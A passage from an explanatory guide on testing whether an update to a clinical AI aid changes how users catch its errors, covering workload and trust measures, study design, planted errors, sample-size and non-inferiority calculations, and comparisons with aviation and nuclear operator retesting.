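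A shorter decision time may mean that the new version is easier to use or that people have stopped checking its outputs. In the invented figures below, 90% of those outputs are right.

| | Old version | New version, more efficient users | New version, users who check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time when the output is right | 30 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Median time when the output is wrong | 60 s | 60 s | 25 s |
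| Wrong outputs caught | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The overall median would be a little over 20 seconds for both groups of users, since most outputs are right. The difference appears only in the times for wrong outputs, because efficient users slow down when something looks wrong and the others do not. But a long decision time does not prove that someone checked properly, so the tester has to interpret it alongside the share of errors caught.

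Slower decisions can reveal a problem that acceptance rates don't show, as they did with Dixon's false-alarm-prone aid. Because people get faster as they learn a test, half the participants should start with the new version of the AI system and half with the old.

### Workload

An update can make the work more tiring even if decisions and decision times don't change. The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the user rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A higher score always means a heavier load, so for performance 0 is perfect and 100 is failure.

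In the full version, the user also goes through all 15 possible pairs of these aspects and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times she chooses an aspect is its weight:

workload = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
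| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 990 |

This invented radiologist has a weighted score of 66. Many testers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which would give her a score of 50. Either method is acceptable, but a tester who uses one for the old version and the other for the new could find a large change where there was none.

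The six ratings are worth reporting separately, because an update might reduce effort and increase frustration by the same amount, and a combined score could hide both changes. Users normally fill in the questionnaire after a whole session, so it can't show which cases caused difficulty. A lower workload score, like a shorter decision time, is ambiguous because it may mean that users are accepting every output without checking it.

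### Trust

One established questionnaire is the trust scale for automated systems that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. Users rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, for example that the system is reliable, and five express distrust, for example that it is deceptive. The tester usually reverses the distrust ratings, so that 1 becomes 7, then averages all 12 ratings.

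People's reports of how much they rely on an AI are a weak guide to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance did follow the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance, so a fall in self-reported reliance after an update could indicate better checking.

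The apartment experiments found a similar gap. In the first, participants were 0.25 points more confident, on a five-point scale, in the predictions of a simple model they could inspect than in those of a complex one they could not. Yet their own prices were equally close to both models' predictions. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment, so it may not have been reliable.

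Raees and Papangelis suggest several reasons for such gaps. People may trust a system because it agrees with them, without judging its advice, or may have to rely on one they distrust. A nurse with 30 patients might doubt an early-warning system but still depend on it because she can't watch everyone. Trust is also a general impression, while reliance varies from case to case. A doctor could rate her trust in a fracture detector at six out of seven and still sensibly reject its readings of children's wrists.

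Trust scores are especially uninformative after an update that introduces new errors, because users can't lower their trust in response to errors they haven't noticed. The scores are more useful for explaining changes in users' behavior. If users begin to reject correct advice, low trust would suggest that they doubt the system, while high trust would suggest another cause, such as a confusing display.

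### What each measure detects and misses

The rates for wrong advice are calculated only from cases where the AI's output is wrong. Even a large test may contain few of these, so the number of wrong outputs required largely determines how many cases the test needs.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Users reject outputs more or less often than before | Whether the rejected outputs were wrong |
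| Acceptance of wrong advice | AI errors that reach the final decision | Whether the AI persuaded users or they would have made the same mistake alone |
| Rejection of right advice | Good advice that users waste | AI errors that they accept |
| Omission errors | Problems that users overlook when the system is silent | How many they would overlook without the system, unless a comparison group works without it |
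| Change from first to final answer | Whether advice corrects or spoils users' own answers | Mistakes that the user and the AI share from the start, and how people behave when nobody asks for a first answer |
| Change in confidence | Reassurance or doubt that leaves the answer the same | Whether the new confidence is justified, unless the tester separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Weight of advice | How far users move a numerical estimate towards the AI's | Whether the move brought them closer to the truth |
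| Decision time | Delays, hesitation and possible loss of checking | Why the time changed |
| NASA-TLX | Strain and frustration that decisions do not reveal | Which cases caused them, and whether a lower load means less checking |
| Trust scale | Users' general attitude to the system | Which outputs they accept, and errors they have not noticed |

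## Designing the test and setting the pass mark

To find out how often users accept wrong advice, a tester has to show them some. How much of it they see, and under what conditions, can change the result as much as the update does. The developer should therefore settle the design in writing before anyone takes part, in this order:

1. State the feared effect.
2. Choose what to compare the new version with.
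3. Recruit people who know the old version and people who don't.
4. Select the cases, including the new errors.
5. Plant wrong outputs if there are too few real ones.
6. Choose a desk study, a full simulation or silent running beside live work.
7. Fix the pass mark, which determines how many people and cases the test needs.

### The feared effect and the comparison

A tester can plan the study from a specific hypothesis, such as "Doctors who know version 1 will overlook more of the wrist fractures that version 2 leaves unmarked." From this she can work out which doctors to recruit, which X-rays to include and which rate to compare. "Doctors may trust version 2 too much" is too vague to measure. Writing the hypothesis down before the test also stops the developer from choosing the most flattering measure afterwards. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol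 and analysis plan for a trial of faulty advice from a language model. It is dated 28 May 2025, about three weeks before the trial began.

The main comparison is between the old version and the new one. If an update changes only the display, both groups should see the same outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used this design with 72 physicians, who worked through six written cases. Both groups could consult the same advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a score and traffic-light colour for each piece of advice. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The display probably explains the difference, but the trial doesn't show which part of it helped.

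A group without AI can serve as a baseline. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background and the doctors did not see its output.

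In 51 consultations, doctors could see the assistant's main suggestion and it was wrong. The doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Seeing the suggestion therefore seems to account for about 17 of the 57 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance.

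The no-AI group should work as people normally do. Cusacovich and colleagues did not let doctors in either group look anything up. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it, after statistical adjustment. The gain might be smaller for doctors who could check a guideline or ask a colleague. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

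Every physician in Qazi's trial had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. As Sánchez notes, the trial therefore shows that the course didn't prevent harm from wrong advice, but not whether the course reduced that harm. A developer who wants to rely on training to make an update safe needs a comparison group that did not receive the training.

### Recruiting participants

The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors testing treats groups of users as separate populations if their different characteristics would probably affect how they use a device. By that standard, experienced users of the old version and people new to the system are two populations. The guidance recommends testing at least 15 participants from each and normally excluding the manufacturer's employees.

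Professional experience matters too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating 19 times out of 30 without AI but only 7 times with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 both with and without AI. Each group was too small to represent radiologists in general.

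Participants can also influence each other. Cusacovich and colleagues accepted at most one doctor per clinic, partly because doctors at the same clinic might warn each other about the assistant's mistakes.

### Selecting cases and planting errors

The comparison of old and new outputs has already identified the cases to include. Any errors that testers plant among them have to be believable, because an absurd recommendation would only test whether doctors are paying attention. Testers can model these errors on ones the new version made in other cases, then ask specialists who won't take part in the test whether they look plausible. The planted errors need to include both false alarms and problems that the system fails to flag.

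In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. The second figure was much closer to the inexperienced group's than to the very experienced group's.

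In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues instead gave right and wrong advice to different groups. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
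|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Some physicians in the group with errors may never have seen one, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect. A tester should record who opened the advice and in which cases.

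Researchers shouldn't plant errors in live care, where they could harm a patient. After the test, they should tell participants about the planted errors so that participants don't judge real products by them.

### Desk study, simulation or silent running

In a desk study, participants judge recorded or written cases on a screen. This is fairly close to a radiologist's normal work, but much less like a nurse's work looking after several patients. Cusacovich's simulated consultations were more realistic than written cases because doctors had to decide what to ask, but the doctors worked from home and could not examine anyone. In 16 of the 260 consultations, the language model that played the patient departed from its instructions. The main result stayed about the same when those consultations were excluded.

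A full simulation recreates the workplace. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, built a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care physicians saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI, and could then change their doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

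Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, and the first was always safe. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a second opinion as stops raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. A system tested against a pass mark of 90% could therefore pass or fail depending on whether the tester counted those requests. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%, so a test that didn't allow such requests could make juniors look less safe than they are.

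The simulation also showed things a desk study could not. In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind, and two junior physicians switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it. Eye-tracking data, usable for 19 physicians, showed that they looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but did not look at its explanations more often. However, the physicians had no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that defining "unsafe" so cautiously could make physicians look better at stopping unsafe advice.

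Before the test with users, the new version should run silently, processing live cases without anyone using its outputs. This shows what users will have to respond to, though not how they will respond. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google mammography system that ran this way at 12 British sites on 9,266 cases. The run revealed a shift in the data that required recalibrating the system's threshold. A developer that finds such a problem after testing users may have to test them again, because a new threshold changes how many alerts they see.

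### How a test can mislead

Too many errors can make participants suspicious, and error rates were high in the studies above. A third of the AI recommendations in Festor's study were unsafe, 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch's were wrong after the first ten, and physicians in Qazi's could meet errors in half their cases. Real error rates vary by type of error. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* combined studies of mammography AI and estimated false negatives at 0.02% to 0.12% and false positives at 11% to 72%, depending on the threshold. A test could therefore include many false alarms and still resemble normal screening, but many missed cancers would make it unrealistic.

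A run of correct outputs at the start, as in Dratsch's and Festor's studies, helps establish trust. Testers can also show each participant fewer AI errors and recruit more participants. At the end, they can ask participants how often the AI seemed wrong. If the answers are much higher than users of the real product would give, the test probably underestimates how much wrong advice those users accept.

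The first error a participant notices may also change how she treats every later output. Her mistakes before then are the best guide to behaviour on a ward where errors are rare, but each participant provides only one first error. If 60 people use each version and about 20% accept their first error, the estimated difference between versions is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Testers should report first errors separately and vary where they fall. However, *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites an experiment in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones.

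Disease is usually much more common in test cases than in practice, and this can change people's judgement as well as the calculated results. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists reread 758 screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They did not tell the radiologists how common cancer was.

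| | Original screening | Test without AI | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that led to a recall (sensitivity) | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Healthy women not recalled (specificity) | 98% | 67% | 86% |

Adjusting the test results to a normal cancer rate wouldn't correct this. Among 1,000 women, six of them with cancer, the results without AI would imply about 328 unnecessary recalls, compared with about 20 at the original specificity. Part of the gap may exist because the original radiologists could see biopsy histories and reported symptoms. But a tester who compared only the last two columns would conclude that AI makes radiologists miss cancers, when it may mainly have moved them back towards their normal caution about recalls.

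The order of the sessions is another problem in that study. Everyone read the mammograms without AI first and with AI six weeks later. The average time for two radiologists to read an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds, but part of that drop may have come from having seen the images before. Having some radiologists start with the AI would have reduced this problem. Testers should also give each person equal numbers of cases with and without the AI. Cusacovich and colleagues left the allocation entirely to chance, and one doctor had 15 consultations with the assistant and only five without.

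Finally, a session can end before users adapt. Six patients in 45 minutes, as in Festor's simulation, may be too few for a physician to learn where a system fails or to grow tired of its alerts. Adaptation could make results better or worse. Cusacovich and colleagues tested whether the assistant's effect changed over each doctor's 20 consultations, but their results were too imprecise to show whether it grew or shrank. The FDA's guidance allows repeated use in a test if a device has a learning curve, and recommends a gap after training because people forget. For a system used daily, several sessions over a few weeks would be more informative than one long session, especially if the tester compares the first with the last.

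### What fifteen participants can show

The FDA's usual minimum of 15 people per group is enough to find common problems. If a problem affects a share p of users, the probability that at least one of n participants shows it is:

probability of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a problem that affects 5% of users, 15 participants give 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%, little better than a coin toss.

| Share of users affected | Chance that 15 participants show it | Participants needed for a 90% chance |
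|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 11 |
| 10% | 79% | 22 |
| 5% | 54% | 45 |
| 1% | 14% | 230 |

According to Outsourced Pharma (2019), the figure of 15 participants per group comes from a study by Faulkner, who collected data from 60 people with different levels of computer experience. Borsci reports the claim that this many should find 90% to 97% of usability problems. By the formula, that would hold for problems that affect about 14% to 21% of users. Borsci argues that no number chosen in advance can guarantee a reliable assessment, and the FDA's guidance makes the same point in its appendices.

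A test with 15 participants also can't measure a rate. If none of them accepts a dangerous recommendation, the true share of users who would accept it could still be as high as 18%. Slides from the National Academies describe such tests as qualitative, with testers looking for serious errors and asking participants why they happened. That method is better for finding a confusing button than for assessing automation bias, because some users will accept some wrong advice with any version. To find out whether they accept more of it after an update, the developer has to compare rates.

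### How many wrong outputs a test needs

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that an update is safe, although it is often taken to. In Cusacovich's study, the difference in matching wrong diagnoses was not significant, but its confidence interval ran from −2.7 to +36.8 points, so the results were compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a large worsening.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer fixes a margin, the largest worsening it will tolerate, and the update passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. If users accept a share p of wrong outputs with both versions, the number of wrong-advice decisions needed for each version is:

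decisions per version = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

The 1.96 means that an update that worsens acceptance by exactly the margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 1.28 means that an update that changes nothing has a 90% chance of passing (90% power). With p at 20% and a margin of 10 points, the result is 10.5 × 0.32 / 0.01, or about 337 decisions.

That would be enough if every decision came from a different person. But a trusting doctor accepts many wrong outputs and a sceptical one accepts few, so 12 decisions by one doctor tell us less than 12 decisions by 12 doctors. The correlation between decisions by the same person, ρ, measures this similarity. If each person sees m wrong outputs:

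people per version = decisions per version × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If each person sees 12 wrong outputs and the correlation is 0.1, the bracket equals 2.1, and the test needs 337 × 2.1 / 12, or about 59 people for each version. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples that number to about 236.

Showing each person more wrong outputs helps less and less. The table uses the 10-point margin and assumes that 10% of outputs are wrong.

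| Wrong outputs per person | Cases per person | People per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 337 |
| 3 | 30 | 135 |
| 6 | 60 | 85 |
| 12 | 120 | 59 |
| 24 | 240 | 47 |

The top row also shows what the test would need to measure first errors with the same precision. Even with unlimited cases, the test would need at least 34 people for each version.

The number of people needed also depends heavily on the update's true effect. If the new version really raises acceptance from 20% to 23%, the test needs 127 people per version to have a 90% chance of staying inside the 10-point margin. If it lowers acceptance to 15%, 24 people per version are enough.

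None of the four main studies in this section came close to 337 independent decisions. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.1, since the true value may differ between studies.

| Study | People who could see wrong advice | Wrong outputs each | Wrong-advice decisions | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 | 324 | 154 |
| Festor and colleagues | 38 | 2 | 76 | 69 |
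| Qazi and colleagues | 22 | 3 | up to 66 | up to 55 |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 | about 4 | 51 | about 40 |

These studies looked for large effects, and Dratsch and Qazi found them. Ruling out a moderate effect takes far more data. A test the size of Festor's simulation could detect a very large drop in checking but would probably miss a rise of 10 points.

### Using the same people and cases twice

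In a crossover design, every participant uses both versions. A trusting doctor then raises the acceptance rate for both, and much of her influence cancels out when the tester subtracts one from the other. If ρ₂ is the correlation between a person's decisions with the old version and her decisions with the new one:

people in total = decisions per version × [1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρ₂] / m

Suppose ρ is 0.1 and ρ₂ is 0.05, so that about half of a doctor's general tendency carries over between versions. With 12 wrong outputs per version, the test needs about 43 people in total if each person uses both versions, instead of two groups of 59. But each person must review twice as many cases, and someone who catches an error with one version may be more careful with the other. If that effect is the main concern, separate groups are safer.

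These formulas treat all wrong outputs as equally hard to catch. In reality, an update might make doctors worse at one kind of fracture and better at another, so a test with 12 unusual X-rays could mislead however many doctors took part. A multi-reader, multi-case design has many people read many of the same cases, and its analysis allows for both sources of variation. When each person uses both versions, a simple form is:

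variance of the difference = 2 × [A / people + B / cases + C / (people × cases)]

Here A measures how much the update's effect varies between people, B how much it varies between cases, and C is the remaining random variation. "Cases" means wrong outputs. Recruiting more people reduces A and C but leaves B untouched. With invented values of 0.008, 0.005 and 0.139, the 10-point margin and 90% power require:

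| Wrong outputs in the test | People, if everyone sees all of them |
|---|---|
| 12 | 331 |
| 24 | 52 |
| 36 | 36 |

Doubling the number of wrong outputs from 12 to 24 cuts the number of people needed by almost 280. If testers draw each person's 12 wrong outputs from a shared pool of 60, about 50 people are enough.

The pool also keeps doctors' memory of earlier X-rays from affecting the results, because each doctor can see different X-rays with each version. Every X-ray appears with the old version for some doctors and with the new version for others. This works for planted errors and display changes, but real new errors occur only in the new version, so testers have to compare them with errors of similar difficulty from the old one.

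The design is efficient when a case takes 30 seconds. The brain aneurysm study got 360 readings from nine readers and 20 scans. A simulation like Festor's takes about seven minutes per patient, so 120 cases would take each physician 14 hours. A developer might therefore use a desk study to compare acceptance rates and a smaller simulation to look for problems that appear only in a realistic setting.

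### An example pass rule

The margin should reflect how much harm the developer is prepared to risk, because a margin chosen for convenience can be too generous. In the retrospective part of its evaluation, the Google mammography system was allowed a margin of 5%. Its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2% for the first radiologist, so it raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. If the margin meant five percentage points, the system could have raised almost 50 more per 1,000 than the radiologist and still passed.

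One way to choose a margin is to calculate how much worse users could get before they cancelled the AI's improvement:

break-even rate = old rate × old number of AI errors / new number of AI errors

Suppose version 1 of a fracture detector makes 60 false marks per 1,000 X-rays and doctors accept 20% of them, or 12. Version 2 makes 40 false marks, so doctors would have to accept 30% to reach 12 again, which gives a margin of 10 percentage points. Version 1 also leaves 30 fractures unmarked, of which doctors miss 30%, or nine. Version 2 leaves 20 unmarked, so doctors would have to miss 45% to reach nine again, which gives a margin of 15 percentage points.

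These are the largest margins the developer could defend, because an update at the break-even rate brings no benefit. The developer should repeat the calculation for important groups of cases. If version 1 made no errors on wrists, the formula sets the limit on accepted errors there at zero, and the developer would have to argue that gains for other patients justify any new wrist errors.

The rule might then read:

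- Accepted errors: acceptance of false marks rises by less than 10 points.
- Missed cases: the share of unmarked fractures that doctors miss rises by less than 15 points.
- Decision time: the mean time per X-ray rises by less than 10%.

The update must meet all three limits, with the whole 95% confidence interval below the limit in each case. The time limit also needs a reason, such as the number of patients waiting. Under the FDA's guidance, timing is acceptable in validation tests only for tasks that the manufacturer has defined in advance as time-critical. A time limit can be hard to meet. In Cusacovich's study, consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer on average, and the published figures imply an interval of roughly 1% to 21%.

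Requiring an update to pass all three criteria makes a harmless update more likely to fail, without making a harmful one more likely to pass. If the criteria were independent and each had 90% power, a harmless update would pass all three only 73% of the time. Raising the power of each to about 96.5% restores the overall figure to 90%. In the crossover design with a pool of 60 errors, that increases the number of doctors needed from 50 to 74.

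Suppose the developer recruits 80, half of them experienced users of version 1. Each doctor reads 240 X-rays with each version, spread over several sessions, including 12 false marks and 12 unmarked fractures. About 10% of the outputs are therefore wrong, not far from the 9% that version 1 produces in practice. The invented results are:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change (95% confidence interval) | Limit | Result |
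|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False marks accepted | 20% | 23% | +3 points (−2 to +8) | +10 points | Pass |
| Unmarked fractures missed | 30% | 41% | +11 points (+5 to +17) | +15 points | Fail |
| Mean time per X-ray | 30 s | 27 s | −10% (−14% to −6%) | +10% | Pass |

Version 2 fails because the upper end of the interval implies that doctors would miss more than nine unmarked fractures per 1,000 X-rays, even though the best estimate is a fall from nine to about eight. A possible reason, suggested by the shorter reading time, is that doctors are searching unmarked bones less carefully.

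The developer can't now widen the limit to 20 points or keep rerunning the same test until the update passes. It could change the display, for example by asking doctors to confirm they have looked at the whole image, or offer more training. Under the FDA's guidance, promising better instructions or training after a failed critical task is not enough without new data showing that the remedy works, so the developer would have to test the remedy too, with X-rays the participants have not seen.

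## Operator retesting in aviation, nuclear power and driving

Regulators outside medicine also have to judge how people will respond to a changed system. In each of the four cases below, someone changed a system or an operator's task and relied on an assumption about what people would do. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight control system, the collision-avoidance system TCAS II and nuclear control rooms involve conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote. The fourth case, Tesla's Autopilot, is AI because it uses machine learning to interpret camera images.

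### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an older airliner, with larger engines that tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a system called MCAS to counter this. When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. A false reading from a single sensor could activate it.

Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it immediately. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would switch off the electric motor that drives the stabiliser by following a memorised procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing used these assumptions for all its models and that they were consistent with guidance from the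 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design needed.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, so they saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose dropping. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this. On a real aircraft, the same fault also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. In March 2016, Boeing revised MCAS to improve how the aircraft behaved near a stall at low speed. Pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

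Three crews later faced the sensor fault together with its alerts.

| Flight | How the crew responded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | Switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered the nose-down movements with the trim switches more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few | 189 people died |
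| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Apparently switched off the electric trim while the aircraft was still pushing nose-down, then switched it back on shortly before impact | 157 people died |

None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. The investigators were working from preliminary accident reports, and they acknowledged that training, design and earlier experience can also affect a pilot's response. A simulator test could have measured the alerts' effect by giving some crews only the stabiliser movement and others the complete sensor fault.

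The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which cover three things:

- Manufacturers that assume an immediate and correct response should consider every alert that could accompany the fault, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB wanted this for the 737 MAX and all other large American airliners, and asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators.
- The FAA should develop methods to check assumptions about pilots, then build them into its rules and guidance.
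- The FAA should set standards for cockpit tools that tell pilots which action to take first, and require aircraft to have them.

A joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that no method existed to estimate how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019 but that certification did not require them.

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union first had airline crews with different levels of experience fly the revised procedures in a simulator, to decide what training pilots needed. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require safety assessments that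 consider realistic pilot response times, and to have manufacturers update those assessments after each further significant change. This comes close to a duty to revalidate, but a manufacturer with suitable data could still estimate a realistic response time without a new test.

### "Adjust vertical speed" becomes "Level off"

TCAS II detects aircraft on a collision course and gives pilots spoken instructions, called resolution advisories, for avoiding them. Version 7.0, which came into use in Europe in 2000, included the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It meant that pilots should reduce their rate of climb or descent to 0, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2009). The spoken words did not include "up" or "down", so pilots had to get the rest of the instruction from a display.

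The wording relied on pilots to understand that "adjust" always meant "reduce vertical speed". The aviation safety article *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that analysts who monitored recorded and reported events found many cases in which pilots increased it instead, which could take them towards the other aircraft.

IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, described this as the only advisory whose spoken words did not make the required manoeuvre clear. In many other cases, pilots who followed the advisory flew past the altitude air traffic control had cleared them for, often triggering an advisory for another aircraft above or below.

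"Many cases" is not an error rate, but even a low rate would matter because this advisory made up nearly two-thirds of all resolution advisories in European airspace. If, hypothetically, pilots responded to it the wrong way 2% of the time, there would be about 13 wrong responses in every 1,000 resolution advisories of all kinds.

Version 7.1 replaced the wording with "Level off, level off". EUROCONTROL's pilot briefing, *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), tells pilots to reduce their vertical speed to zero promptly, without waiting to reach the next flight level. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, says the change was made because pilots had unintentionally responded incorrectly. The new instruction replaces four possible targets with one. An aircraft that could safely have continued climbing at 1,000 feet per minute now has to stop climbing, but its pilots have less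 to interpret.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes how engineers tested the new logic in more than eight million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft, based on real flight tracks from American airspace. They tested whether "Level off" made encounters safer, and they tested a second change in version 7.1, which lets the system reverse an advisory, for example from climb to descend, when one pilot ignores it. The engineers checked whether this second change helped when one pilot ignored the advisory. They also checked whether it did any harm when both pilots obeyed, which resembles a search for new errors.

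Simulated encounters can show what happens if pilots obey, disobey or fly the wrong way, but not how often real crews will do each. A developer would need to test crews in a flight simulator to find that out. The developer could play both wordings to crews in identical encounters and compare how many flew the wrong way and how long they took to respond.

Later monitoring could answer the same question. *“Level off, level off” RA* (2014), an issue of EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin, illustrates responses to the new advisory with two events. These can help pilots understand the manoeuvre, but they can't show how much the wrong-way rate fell. That would require the number of wrong responses and total advisories for both the old and new versions.

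Responses to TCAS advisories are easier to check than responses to most medical AI. The correct direction is known when the advisory is issued, and the aircraft records which way it went, so analysts can identify a wrong response without judging the pilot's reasons. To learn whether a doctor was right to dismiss a sepsis alert, a hospital has to find out what happened to the patient.

### Changes to operators' actions in nuclear plants

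In their safety analyses, nuclear plants count on operators to take certain actions in an emergency, such as starting a pump. A plant may need permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change one of these actions. *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764; Higgins, O'Hara and colleagues, 2007) sets out how the NRC reviews such changes. An earlier NRC text gives the example of an operator doing by hand what an automatic system used to do.

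The review has two phases. Reviewers first use the plant's risk model to estimate how much the action affects the risk of reactor core damage, and assign it to one of three levels of importance. They then examine the human factors evidence in as much detail as that level requires. They thoroughly review the task, controls, procedures, training and evidence that operators can act in time if the action is of high importance, but do little more than confirm the level if it is low.

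Suppose a plant replaces two automatic functions with manual ones. Operators now have 20 minutes to start an emergency pump, or the core may overheat. They also have to reset a ventilation fan, which has three backups. The pump task would probably get the detailed review and the fan task only a brief one, even though pressing the wrong button is equally easy in both.

The FDA's definition of a critical task leaves out probability. A nuclear plant can take probability into account because it already has a risk model that covers equipment failures and operators' errors. Few hospitals have a comparable model for an AI system. A hospital without one that guessed the probabilities could wrongly exempt a dangerous change from testing.

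NUREG-1764 deals with changes to particular actions. The NRC's broader guidance, NUREG-0711, covers a plant's whole human factors programme. *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* (2025) explains that the programme has twelve elements, from planning and analysis through design and validation to monitoring operators' performance once the plant is running. The sixth identifies important human actions, so that designers can make errors less likely and help operators detect and recover from those that occur.

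Validation includes a large test called integrated system validation. Complete crews operate a realistic simulator of the control room, with its actual displays, alarms and procedures. The guidance covers each part of the test:

- **Crews:** they should represent the people who will run the plant, including their normal roles and numbers. People from the design team should not take part.
- **Scenarios:** these include normal operation, accidents, and failures of equipment, instruments and displays. They should also include the important human actions and difficult conditions, such as a heavy workload.
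- **Measures:** testers record what happens to the plant, whether crews complete their tasks correctly and in time, how well they understand the situation and how heavy their workload is.
- **Acceptance criteria:** testers set these before the test. Some measures decide whether the design passes, while others help explain why a crew had trouble. If a crew fails a pass-or-fail measure, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the design is acceptable.

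For example, a scenario might begin with a leak in a cooling pipe and then add a failed pressure gauge. The crew would have to start the emergency pump within 20 minutes. If the crew took 25 minutes, the design would fail that criterion even if they rated the new display as excellent. Workload scores and a replay of the session might show that the alarm for the failed gauge had covered the pump's status.

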